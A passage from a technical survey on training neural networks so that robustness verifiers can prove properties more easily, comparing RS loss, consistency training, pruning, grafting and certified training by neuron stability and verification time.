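RS loss requires bounds for every neuron at every training step. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid this by comparing the network's behaviour at two points. For a training image x and a nearby image x′, they collect a layer's pre-activations into two vectors, v and v′, and compute the cosine similarity

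(v · v′) / (|v| × |v′|),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. They add up the similarities of all the hidden layers, giving less weight to larger layers, and subtract a measure of how much the network's output changes. Training then minimises the ordinary classification loss minus β times this total, where β sets the importance of consistency.

Most images near x change few neurons, so an inner loop searches for an x′ with low consistency. It starts from a random point in the input box, takes ten small steps in the direction that reduces consistency most, and moves the point back into the box whenever a step leaves it. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to make the network more consistent between x and x′.

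Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute for stability. If a layer's pre-activations change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the second neuron switches off but the similarity is still 0.9998. If they change from (1, 10) to (10, 1), neither neuron switches but the similarity falls to about 0.2. Neurons with large pre-activations dominate the measure, while those most likely to switch have pre-activations near zero. The method also checks only one nearby point at a time, so a verifier still has to establish which neurons are stable.

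Even so, the method worked well in experiments. Liu and colleagues used the method to train convolutional networks on MNIST for a radius of 0.3 and compared them with networks trained with RS loss and with two kinds of adversarial training. For the largest network, with about two million parameters, the verifier proved 46.3% of the properties at a radius of 0.2, compared with at most 2.3% for the other three methods. At that radius, 68.7% of its neurons were stable, compared with at most 17.2% for the others. Its test accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 99.1% to 99.3%. At the full radius of 0.3, more than half of its neurons were still stable, but the verifier could not prove any property within 120 seconds for any of the four networks.

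Test accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10. In networks of three sizes trained for a radius of 8/255, it was 51.8%, 54.9% and 64.9%, compared with 62.8%, 69.5% and 75.5% after standard adversarial training. At that radius, the verified share rose from 0.5% to 7.5% for the smallest network and from zero to 0.5% for the largest.

A larger β increases stability but lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues varied β for the smallest CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, with 50 verification queries for each setting.

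| β | Test accuracy (%) | Stable share (%) | Verified share (%) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 72.2 | 42.1 | 22 | 45.4 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 60.9 | 34 | 39.9 |
| 6 | 67.1 | 71.8 | 32 | 23.7 |
| 9 | 66.0 | 74.3 | 32 | 19.4 |

The first six points of accuracy bought proofs for a third of the queries. The next four bought faster answers but no additional proofs. (The drop from 34% to 32% is a single query.)

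### Why RS loss did well in one study and badly in another

In Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, RS loss led to fewer stable neurons than standard adversarial training. In the smallest network at a radius of 0.1, 68.0% of neurons were stable with RS loss and 84.7% with adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, found that RS loss removed almost two thirds of the unstable neurons at the same radius.

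Xiao and colleagues added RS loss to a training recipe and changed nothing else. Liu and colleagues compared separate recipes, which produced networks with different accuracies. Their adversarially trained network had a test accuracy of 98.2%, and the one trained with RS loss reached 98.9%, so part of the difference between the two networks may reflect a different balance between accuracy and stability.

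Their other experiments support this explanation. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, RS loss usually produced a higher percentage of stable neurons than standard adversarial training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks to similar accuracies for a radius of 2/255, RS loss produced a higher percentage at all three network sizes: 60.9% against 50.8%, 49.4% against 39.4%, and 21.9% against 17.0%.

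The training radius may also matter. Liu and colleagues trained each MNIST network for a radius of 0.3 and tested it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while Xiao and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. A larger box widens the bounds, which pushes more neurons into the flat part of the tanh function. Xiao and colleagues saw a sign of this problem when they trained with plain interval bounds instead of their tighter ones. The networks with RS loss then had more unstable neurons than those without it (217 against 198 at a radius of 0.2, and 179 against 161 at 0.3).

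Finally, Xiao and colleagues searched for a suitable penalty weight for each dataset and radius, while Liu and colleagues reused the original settings on other architectures. Neither study tested these explanations separately. An auditor therefore can't infer a network's share of stable neurons from the name of its training method.

When networks of similar accuracy are compared, which is fairer, the newer method, consistency training, has a large advantage over RS loss only in the largest network. The verified share there was 25.6% with consistency training and 2.5% with RS loss. It was 46.0% against 44.5% in the smallest network and 45.5% against 41.5% in the medium one. Both methods also produced less accurate networks than training without any robustness method. With consistency training, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.0% in the smallest network, from 80.6% to 74.0% in the medium one,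 and from 84.2% to about 77% in the largest.

### Shifting and pruning neurons

A neuron that rarely changes state across the training data may not need its ReLU. Xiao and colleagues used this idea in all their main MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including those without RS loss. If a neuron was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced its output with zero. If it was off for fewer than 10%, they removed the ReLU and let the pre-activation pass through. On MNIST with a radius of 0.1, this reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 503 to 278 and the solving time from 11.71 to 6.43 seconds, while test accuracy fell by 0.05 points.

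Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, make similar changes repeatedly during training. Their method, bias shaping, finds the unstable neurons closest to being stable and changes their biases just enough to stabilise them. If a neuron's upper bound is closer to zero, the method lowers the bias until the neuron is always off. If the lower bound is closer, it raises the bias until the neuron is always on.

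In the three-neuron example, B's pre-activation is x − 0.5. Raising the bias by 0.2 changes it to x − 0.3, which is never negative on the box of radius 0.2 around 0.5. B is now always on in the box, f equals 4.1 throughout it, and a verifier can prove without splitting that f stays above 4. But f(0.5) has dropped from 4.5 to 4.1. The breakpoint has also moved to 0.3, so B is now unstable on boxes around that point. In a real network, further training can recover some of the lost accuracy, and the breakpoint does little harm if it ends up where there are no data.

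Stable pruning, the paper's other new method, removes neurons instead. It sets to zero the weights and biases of unstable neurons whose upper bound is only slightly above zero. Removing these neurons loses little output. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation runs from −2.2 to 0.2 outputs at most 0.2 in the box. The remaining neurons adapt as training continues.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods and RS loss with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable. The simplest used only the pre-activations of the training images, and the most precise computed optimised linear bounds. They trained two fully connected MNIST classifiers, with two and six layers of 256 neurons, and a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier. Verifiers had solved about 90% of the problems in the field's 2022 competition within 30 seconds, so Xu and colleagues chose harder problems, with radii at which proofs and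 counterexamples were about equally common.

RS loss increased the share of stable neurons by more than 26 points in the two-layer network and by 55 in the six-layer one, without reducing accuracy. In the two-layer network, adding bias shaping to RS loss raised the share by another seven points but lowered accuracy by just over one point. The convolutional network already had a very high share of stable neurons, and stable pruning, which worked best there, added only about one point.

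Stability training also multiplied the number of verification problems solved by up to 5.92, depending on the network and verifier, without reducing accuracy. One verifier, MN-BaB, already solved every problem for the two-layer network, but training with RS loss made it 14 times faster, or more than 30 times faster with a drop of about one point in accuracy. A problem counted as solved if the verifier found either a proof or a counterexample, so the networks became easier to check but not necessarily more robust.

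Optimised linear bounds, the most precise estimates, made training with RS loss more than five times slower, and Xu and colleagues could not use them for the convolutional network at all. Three less precise methods gave the best results: plain intervals, symbolic intervals (which track how a neuron depends on the inputs), and estimates from training images alone.

### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

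Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed linearity grafting in 2022. It replaces a neuron's ReLU with a linear function, γz + ω, whose slope γ and constant ω are learned during further training. Pruning is the special case in which both are zero. A grafted neuron is linear on every input box, so it never needs a relaxation or a split, whereas bias shaping stabilises a neuron only on particular boxes. However, each graft permanently removes one of the network's nonlinearities. Xu and colleagues also point out that verifiers and other software may need changes to handle grafted networks.

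Chen and colleagues choose neurons that are often unstable and appear to matter little to the prediction. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead choose the unstable neurons whose relaxation error loosens the output bounds most. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its bounds by the size of its weights in the next layer, and graft the highest-scoring neurons, working backwards from the output.

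Han and Kim tested both methods on a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million parameters at a radius of 2/255. After adversarial training alone, 17.32% of the neurons were unstable, test accuracy was 89.56% and the verified share was 0.2%. The older method reduced the unstable share to 9.21% and raised the verified share to 9.4%. Their own method reduced the unstable share only slightly further, to 8.80%, but raised the verified share to 32.3%. The verified share evidently depended more on which neurons became linear than on how many did. Both methods reduced test accuracy by 10 to 11 points.

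They also added a slope loss, which pushes the slope of the upper line of the ReLU relaxation away from ½ and towards 0 or 1. The slope is u/(u − l), which equals 1 when l = 0 and 0 when u = 0. With slope loss, sparse weights and grafting, the large network had 1.21% unstable neurons and a verified share of 51.4%, but its accuracy was 68.86%, more than 20 points below the original network's.

Too much stability can also reduce the verified share. On MNIST, Han and Kim's full method left only 0.25% of the neurons unstable, compared with 5.05% for the older grafting method combined with RS loss, but its verified share was 81.8%, compared with 95.3%. The more stable network was less robust. Under attack, it classified 86.65% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.70% for the other network, and a verifier cannot prove robustness on images where an attack succeeds.

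### Enlarging the region around each input

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) and Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) instead train the network to keep region boundaries away from the training inputs. Inside the linear region that contains an input x, every pre-activation z is an affine function with a known gradient. The largest input box around x that does not cross a given neuron's boundary therefore has the radius

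|z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖₁,

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of z's slopes. If the smallest of these radii over all neurons is greater than epsilon, the whole input box lies in one region and every neuron is stable. This calculation is exact and needs no interval bounds.

At x = 1 in the three-neuron network, the radii are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 4 for C, so the largest such box has a radius of 0.5. Croce and colleagues penalise each of the nearest boundaries by max(0, 1 − r/γ), where r is the radius for that boundary's neuron and γ is the target radius. With γ = 1, B's penalty is 0.5 and the other two neurons have none. Croce and colleagues add a similar penalty for the decision boundary, because a large linear region does not guarantee a robust prediction.

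Keeping a whole box inside one region is hard. Hanin and Rolnick measured an average distance of at most about 0.008 from an input to the nearest boundary in an MNIST network with 192 neurons. To make every neuron stable on a box of radius 0.1, training would have to move that boundary at least 12 times farther away. The methods can still help without reaching this goal, since each neuron whose boundary leaves the box becomes stable.

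### How certified training affects stability

Certified training includes an incomplete verifier in the training loss. For each training image, the program uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute a lower bound on the margin. The loss is high when this bound is low, so the network learns to make predictions that IBP can prove robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that IBP is at the core of all recent leading methods.

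The effect on stability is indirect. Each layer multiplies the half-widths of its incoming intervals by |W|, the matrix of the absolute values of its weights, so the intervals tend to grow with depth. ReLU can make them narrower. It turns the interval from −3 to −1 into zero and the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1, but leaves the interval from 1 to 3 unchanged. Training can therefore lower the certified loss by keeping the weights small or by keeping neurons off throughout the box.

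Certified training therefore tends to produce stable neurons without counting them. Tsay notes that networks with certified training have fewer unstable neurons than those trained without it. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examines how often a verifier can reuse an intermediate result from one proof in another. Reuse was generally more common after certified training, and in nearly all cases it increased with the number of neurons stable in both proofs. However, the rates varied considerably between layers and datasets.

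Plain IBP tends to reduce accuracy because its loose bounds force the network to be simpler than robustness requires. Newer methods constrain the network less. SABR computes intervals for a smaller box around an adversarial example, so its loss doesn't cover the whole input box. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the certified loss and the loss on an adversarial example. With both methods, a verifier has to check the network's robustness after training.

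Han and Kim compared several methods on one small CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, with a limit of 300 seconds per query. CTBench is a library that implements and tunes certified training methods.

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Unstable neurons (%) | Verified share (%) | Verification time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.13 | 16.74 | 36.7 | 133.64 |
| Original grafting | 73.49 | 5.44 | 48.1 | 51.57 |
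| Han and Kim's grafting | 73.16 | 5.08 | 51.6 | 29.44 |
| The same with slope loss and sparse weights | 71.09 | 3.80 | 52.0 | 14.27 |
| IBP | 61.47 | 1.45 | 49.5 | 4.45 |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52 | 7.43 | 57.0 | 17.32 |
| CTBench | 70.99 | 5.71 | 58.3 | 6.86 |

In this comparison, certified training still produced the most verifiable networks. CTBench had the highest verified share. IBP had the shortest verification time and the fewest unstable neurons, but it also had the lowest accuracy and a lower verified share than MTL-IBP. Grafting preserved slightly more accuracy and took less time to train, about 39 minutes without the slope loss, compared with about 184 for CTBench.

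Liu and colleagues obtained a different result. On MNIST, the verifier proved all 50 properties for a network trained for consistency but 22% of them for one trained with SABR. On CIFAR-10, it proved 54% for the consistency-trained network and 50% for the SABR network. The MNIST comparison is probably weak evidence about certified training in general, because the SABR network had a test accuracy of only 89.25%. By 2018, Mirman and colleagues had reached 99.0% accuracy and a verified share of 96.6% with certified training on MNIST at the same radius. Poor settings most likely explain the weak SABR result.

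Kaulen and colleagues show how much such settings matter. They tuned four methods with the same automated search and compared the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and verified share each reached. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, SABR was best when ordinary accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP reached the highest verified share by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods were broadly comparable. Even plain IBP, which dates from 2018, was among the best of them when ordinary accuracy had priority, so progress at large radii had largely stalled.

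The study also found that published results were too optimistic. Researchers commonly choose settings by their performance on the test set, which lets the settings fit those images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were worse for every method. They compared only methods based on IBP, so their results can't show whether consistency training or grafting would match those methods with equal tuning.

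*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests how training affects verification speed. Its networks share one architecture, seven layers of 250 neurons, but are trained in three ways: normally, with IBP, and with a method that uses sets of inputs. The time limit is deliberately short because verifying a single property can otherwise take days.

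Short time limits for verification may be enough for networks with certified training. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per query, the best combinations of accuracy and verified share stayed the same. For MTL-IBP at a radius of 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They recommend that researchers train networks to be quick to verify instead of increasing time limits to prove a few more properties.

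## Do stability and region counts predict how hard verification will be?

The number of unstable neurons predicts moderately well which of several networks will take longest to verify, but it predicts poorly which queries on one network will run out of time. The number of linear regions is even less useful. A network can have a single linear region and still be extremely hard to verify, and counting the activation regions in a box exactly takes about as much work as the verification itself. Neither measure reflects the margin or the looseness of the verifier's bounds, either of which can determine whether a proof takes a second or never finishes.

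### What small counts guarantee

Mathematical results are the strongest evidence because they hold for every network. Having few unstable neurons limits the number of cases that branch and bound can need, and having few activation regions in the box gives a similar guarantee. With 1,000 activation regions and 5,000 neurons, an algorithm that moves from region to region and checks the property on each needs about five million linear programs, even if hundreds of neurons are unstable. But an exact region count is no use for predicting how hard verification will be, because the algorithm must visit every region to get the count and could have verified the property along the way.

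Having few linear regions does not guarantee easy verification if the count depends only on the function, as it does under definitions R3 to R6. In Stargalla and colleagues' SAT construction, the network for a formula with no solution has one linear region and its output never exceeds zero, yet confirming this is coNP-complete. The number of unstable neurons does suggest that verification could be hard here, because the first-layer neurons that check the clauses switch on and off within the range of possible inputs.

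Verification can be easy even when many neurons are unstable. Adding a constant to the score of the correct class doesn't change the hidden neurons, their bounds or the activation regions. But if the constant exceeds the shortfall in the verifier's first lower bound, the verifier proves a property it couldn't settle before, without any splitting.

### Networks with known answers

If every verifier times out on a trained network, nobody knows whether the property holds. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid this problem with VeriStress-GT, a framework that constructs networks that are robust by design on given input boxes. They ran five verifiers on 225 of the resulting queries, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table shows how many queries each verifier solved for the six constructions most relevant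 here. A dash means the verifier did not support the network.

| Construction | Queries | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contracting layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mutually exclusive pairs | 14 | 13 | 14 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 31 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
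| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |

The first layer is constant on the box. It applies the function t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β) to each input x, where the interval from α to β contains the whole range of x in the box, so both neurons are off and the output is always t. Every later neuron therefore receives the same values throughout the box, which makes it stable. As this stability would predict, the four verifiers that supported these networks needed only 3.6 to 5.6 seconds on average, even though the later part of the network had up to 50 layers.

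These networks contain pairs of unstable neurons that can't both be off. For example, let x range from −1 to 1, and let the two pre-activations be x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1. Each ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. But the pre-activations always add up to 0.2, so the larger one is at least 0.1. The network takes the larger output in each pair and uses the smallest of these values as the score of the correct class. That score is always positive and all other scores are zero, so the network is robust. A relaxation that treats each neuron separately allows both outputs in a pair to be zero, so it fails to prove the network robust.

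The networks had up to 128 such pairs. PyRAT solved all 14 queries in 21 seconds on average, while Marabou solved only two. How much unstable neurons hinder verification therefore depends heavily on the verifier.

**Contracting layers.** Each layer of these convolutional networks multiplies the difference between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor, between 0.70 and 0.98. Troxell and colleagues varied the setting for how much instability to build in from 0.10 to 0.70, but all five verifiers solved all 50 queries. If a neuron's pre-activation barely varies, its relaxation error is small even when the neuron is unstable.

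**Paired biases.** Two neurons share a weighted input s, which runs from −1 to 1, and have biases of 0.1 and −0.1, so both are unstable. The difference ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1) is never negative, but interval bounds treat the two outputs as independent and give a lower bound of −0.9. The score of the correct class is the average of such differences plus a constant, and the other scores are zero. With a constant of 1, the interval bound on the margin is 0.1, which settles the query at once. With a constant of 0.001, the bound is −0.899, and the verifier has to find a better bound or split. The unstable neurons and activation regions are the same in both cases.

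For these queries, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one and set the radius of the box to a fraction of it, from 50% to more than 99.9%. Between 99% and 99.9%, the box hardly grows, so almost the same neurons are unstable, but the margin shrinks towards zero. At 99.9%, several verifiers reported false counterexamples because the remaining margin was smaller than their numerical tolerance.

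These networks can be counterexamples to a general claim about difficulty, but they don't show how common each kind of difficulty is in practice. Most of the constructions also change several properties at once. For example, harder versions of the mutually exclusive pairs have both more instability and looser bounds.

### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues also describe each query by five quantities, which they call its Difficulty Profile. None of these quantities requires access to a verifier's internals.

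| Quantity | How to compute it | Three-neuron example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin | Test many points in the box and take the lowest margin | 0.1 |
| Relative interval gap | Subtract the interval lower bound from the smallest sampled margin, then divide by the size of that margin | 4 |
| Unstable fraction | Use interval bounds to find the share of neurons that are unstable | 1/3 |
| Local-region complexity | Round the margin's gradient at each sampled point, then take the logarithm of the number of different gradients | log 2, about 0.69 |
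| Effective gradient dimension | At each sampled point, divide the squared sum of the gradient's absolute entries by the sum of their squares, then average | 0.5 |

The last column applies these definitions to the three-neuron network, with a threshold of 4 and the box of radius 0.2 around x = 0.5. The interval bound on the margin over this box is −0.3, which gives a gap of (0.1 + 0.3)/0.1 = 4. The slope is 2 on the left half of the box and 0 on the right half, so there are two gradients. With evenly spread samples, the effective dimension is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. In a network with many inputs, the effective dimension is close to r if the margin depends about equally on r of them.

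Troxell and colleagues tested the five quantities using the timeout AUC rather than correlation with running time. The timeout AUC is the probability that a random query that timed out has a higher value of the quantity than a random query that a verifier solved. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They also found that the quantities interact. The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small.

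In two older benchmarks, other quantities seem to explain the hardest queries better than stability and region counts do. The last 16 queries of a benchmark with fully connected MNIST networks had relative interval gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. In a benchmark with convolutional networks, at most two of the five verifiers could prove any one of seven consecutive queries, and all seven had an effective gradient dimension above 1,000. Both observations come from small groups of queries, so they suggest causes but don't establish them.

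In the profile, Troxell and colleagues replaced the number of unstable neurons with the unstable fraction to adjust for network size. They replaced the number of activation patterns with local-region complexity, a rounded, logarithmic version that was more stable. They dropped the total number of neurons, the number of parameters and the depth. Combining the unstable fraction with local-region complexity in a single measure added little.

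Using the fraction of neurons that are unstable makes networks of different sizes easier to compare, but it leaves out the number of unstable neurons, which limits the search. An unstable fraction of 10% means 100 unstable neurons in a network of 1,000 neurons and 10,000 in a network of 100,000.

The input-corner networks show that a query can be hard even when local-region complexity is zero. In these networks, the scores of the wrong classes are convex functions, whose maximum over a box is at a corner, so checking the corners proves robustness. Verifiers nevertheless slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. A local-region complexity of zero means only that the sampled gradients were all the same after rounding. The box can still contain more than one activation region, because the design can place the boundaries of thousands of neurons near its centre.

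### Changing stability while the answer stays the same

A more direct test is to make neurons unstable without changing the correct answer. Li and Nguyen made existing benchmarks harder this way in 2025, according to Troxell and colleagues, who add that the method varies only this one source of difficulty. This test is better evidence that instability causes difficulty than a comparison between different networks.

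The three-neuron network shows how such a change can work in principle. In the box of radius 0.2 around x = 1, neuron B is always on and outputs x − 0.5. Two new neurons can produce the same output:

x − 0.5 = 0.5 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

Both new neurons are unstable because they switch at the centre of the box. The network's output is still 4.5 throughout, but the best lower bound from the standard linear relaxation falls from 4.5 to 4.3. The verifier still proves the property immediately when the threshold is 4, but it now has to split when the threshold is 4.4. The added instability loosens the bounds, which makes this query harder only when the margin is small.

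Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, varied how many stable neurons their verifier could identify in an MNIST network with 4,804 neurons, using a radius of 0.1. After the verifier had bounded the neurons, the solver needed an average of 0.08 seconds and about two subproblems per image. They then computed the bounds over all valid images instead of over the box around each image, so the verifier could no longer identify neurons that were stable only on the box. The average solving time rose to 56 seconds and the average number of subproblems to 650, although the network, the boxes and the correct answers were the same.

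Stability alone accounts for only part of the increase of about 700 times, because the wider bounds also gave the solver a looser description of the neurons that were unstable in both versions.

### Comparing trained networks

Tjeng and colleagues also compared networks with different architectures and training methods. The table shows six of their eleven combinations of network and radius. The first five use MNIST networks with a radius of 0.1, and the last uses a CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 8/255. All numbers except the total number of neurons are averages per image. "Classes ruled out" is the number of classes that the bounds eliminate before the search starts.

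| Network and training | Neurons | Unstable neurons | Classes ruled out | Subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 8 | 46.3 |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected, certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 4,641 | 312.4 |
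| Residual, certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 41 | 15.2 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but verifying the one with more unstable neurons took about 39 times as long. Tjeng and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, which matches the difference in the number of subproblems better than the difference in time. They conclude that verification time depends more on the number of unstable neurons and the number of classes not yet ruled out than on the total number of neurons.

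Networks with more unstable neurons do not always take longer to verify. The network that took longest has only 500 neurons and fewer unstable ones than the large convolutional network, which was verified almost seven times faster. For the slowest network, however, the bounds ruled out none of the classes in advance. The residual network had by far the most unstable neurons but took only 15 seconds per image. It also misclassifies 73% of the test images before any perturbation, and a verifier may be able to settle those queries quickly.

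We can use all eleven combinations to calculate rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Measure | Correlation with average time | Correlation with subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable neurons | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Unstable share | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| All neurons | 0.25 | −0.22 |

The number of unstable neurons predicts total time better than the unstable share does, but the share is the better predictor of search size. One reason is that the total time includes computing the bounds, which takes longer in larger networks. For the small network with certified training, this step took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. Eleven combinations, several of which share an architecture, are too few for precise estimates, but they are enough to show that an auditor can't use the number and the share interchangeably.

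In the small network with certified training, an average of 121 neurons were unstable, but the solver settled more than 95% of the images without splitting any neurons. Only 4.38% of the images were not robust, so the solver proved at least 90% of the images robust without splitting.

### The same architecture with different training

Liu and colleagues verified networks that had the same architecture and radius but were trained differently, so their comparison avoids some of the differences between the networks Tjeng and colleagues used. The table covers Liu and colleagues' two smaller MNIST architectures, M1 and M2, at a radius of 0.2. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

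| Network | Training | Stable share (%) | Seconds per query | Verified share (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | TRADES | 34.8 | 13.7 | 89.5 | 95.7 |
| M1 | Standard adversarial | 65.7 | 12.8 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| M1 | RS loss | 25.2 | 28.0 | 79.0 | 95.0 |
| M1 | Consistency | 64.5 | 7.3 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| M2 | TRADES | 27.7 | 20.8 | 85.6 | 96.0 |
| M2 | Standard adversarial | 66.1 | 30.2 | 71.3 | 88.8 |
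| M2 | RS loss | 20.5 | 39.1 | 71.8 | 95.8 |
| M2 | Consistency | 68.0 | 8.7 | 91.8 | 96.4 |

About 3,130 of M1's 4,804 neurons are unstable after TRADES training, compared with about 1,650 after standard adversarial training. Having roughly half as many unstable neurons took less than one second off each query. Standard adversarial training and consistency training gave M1 almost the same share of stable neurons, but queries took 12.8 seconds with the first and 7.3 seconds with the second. In M2, the network with standard adversarial training was more than twice as stable as the TRADES network but took almost 50% longer to verify.

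A likely reason is that standard adversarial training produced smaller margins. It gave the lowest accuracy under attack for both architectures, which suggests that more images were close to being misclassified.

A verifier can also finish quickly because it finds a counterexample, so average times can make a fragile network's properties look easy to prove. At a radius of 0.3, the verifier took an average of 84.5 seconds per query on the M2 network with standard adversarial training and 95.4 seconds on the TRADES network. Leaving out the queries with counterexamples reverses the order, with 113.0 seconds for standard adversarial training and 108.5 for TRADES. The verifier also proved more properties of the TRADES network (13.3% compared with 8.2%), although only 2.9% of that network's neurons were stable, compared with 37.2% for standard adversarial training.

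Liu and colleagues tested four training methods on three MNIST architectures at three radii. We compared every pair of networks with the same architecture and radius, excluding ties and queries with counterexamples. The network with the larger share of stable neurons was faster to verify in 38 of 47 pairs. But consistency training usually produced both the most stable and the fastest network, which accounts for much of this agreement. Without the consistency-trained networks, the more stable network was faster in 16 of 24 pairs.

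**An image may be robust even if the verifier cannot prove it.** At a radius of 0.3, the verifier proved robustness for none of the images on M3, the largest consistency-trained MNIST network. But the network's accuracy under attack was 91.9%, so most images had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Some of these images may not be robust, because attacks can miss errors. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, a similar attack found errors on 39.22% of the images at a radius of 0.4, while exact verification found them on 48.98%.

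The number of unstable neurons helps explain why M3 was so hard to verify. M3 has 48,064 neurons, and 52.5% of them are stable at this radius, which leaves about 22,800 unstable. Tjeng and colleagues' large convolutional network has the same number of neurons, but after certified training only 576 were unstable at the same radius. Their older verifier left 0.07% of the images undecided. But that network misclassified 11.16% of the unaltered test images, compared with 1.0% for M3. The two studies also used different bounding methods, but this is unlikely to account for a fortyfold difference in the number of unstable neurons.

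The same problem affects comparisons between networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Liu and colleagues' largest consistency-trained network had a stable share of 80.1% and a verified share of 25.6%. Their smallest TRADES network had a lower stable share, 53.0%, but a higher verified share, 38.5%. The larger network has about 62,000 neurons, so more than 12,000 are unstable, while the smaller network has fewer than 8,000 neurons altogether.

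Low robustness can also hide the effect of stability on the verified share. On Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the M2 network with standard adversarial training had a stable share of 47.7%, but the verifier proved only 2.0% of the properties. The TRADES network had a stable share of 31.1% and a verified share of 49.3%. Much of the difference is due to robustness, because accuracy under attack was 30.5% for the first network and 68.9% for TRADES. But the more stable network was also harder to check. Excluding queries with counterexamples, the verifier took 103.5 seconds per query on that network and 40.5 on TRADES.

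### Sparse weights as another explanation

A network with more stable neurons may also have more zero weights, which independently make verification faster. Xiao and colleagues measured how much faster verification of an MNIST network became as they added steps to its training. They made the weights sparse by using an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and by setting very small weights to zero. All the results are for a radius of 0.1.

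| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Verified share (%) | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970.43 |
| With an L1 penalty | 99.00 | 82.17 | 21.99 |
| Also with small weights set to zero | 98.99 | 89.13 | 11.71 |

The two steps cut the average solving time by a factor of about 250, before RS loss or any other method aimed at neuron stability was applied. But the comparison is unfair because the first row covers only 100 images with a limit of an hour each, while the other rows have a limit of 120 seconds. With a 120-second limit in the first row too, its average could be at most 120 seconds, and the reduction at most about tenfold. The percentages of images verified are more informative. The verifier proved robustness for 19% of the images with an hour for each, and for 82% with two minutes for each once the L1 penalty was in place.

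Sparse weights make each linear program smaller, regardless of which neurons are stable. But an L1 penalty can also make neurons stable. The width of a first-layer neuron's range on a box is proportional to the sum of its absolute weights, so when the penalty reduces that sum, fewer ranges include zero. Sparsity can therefore cause both stability and faster verification, and part of the speedup can come from the stability. The three rows do not separate these effects.

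Tjeng and colleagues came closer to separating them with the network that was slowest to verify in their comparison, which has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. They set the smallest 90% of the hidden-layer weights and 25% of the output weights to zero, then increased the rest to keep each layer's sum of absolute weights the same. The hidden neurons' ranges should therefore have been about as wide on average as before. Verification time still fell from 312 to 22 seconds per image, and the share of timeouts fell from 16.45% to 0.79%. Test error rose from 4.18% to 4.93%.

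This suggests that sparsity can help without narrowing the ranges, although the number of unstable neurons may still have changed. It also complicates the comparison between the two small convolutional networks, because the adversarially trained one had an L1 penalty. If the penalty made that network easier to verify, the difference due to instability could be larger than the 39-fold gap in verification time.

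A fair test of stability would compare networks with the same architecture, accuracy and sparsity. Comparing networks trained with and without RS loss comes closest, because both versions already had sparse weights. RS loss made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST, which is substantial but much smaller than the raw differences in verification time between differently trained networks.

### Predicting timeouts

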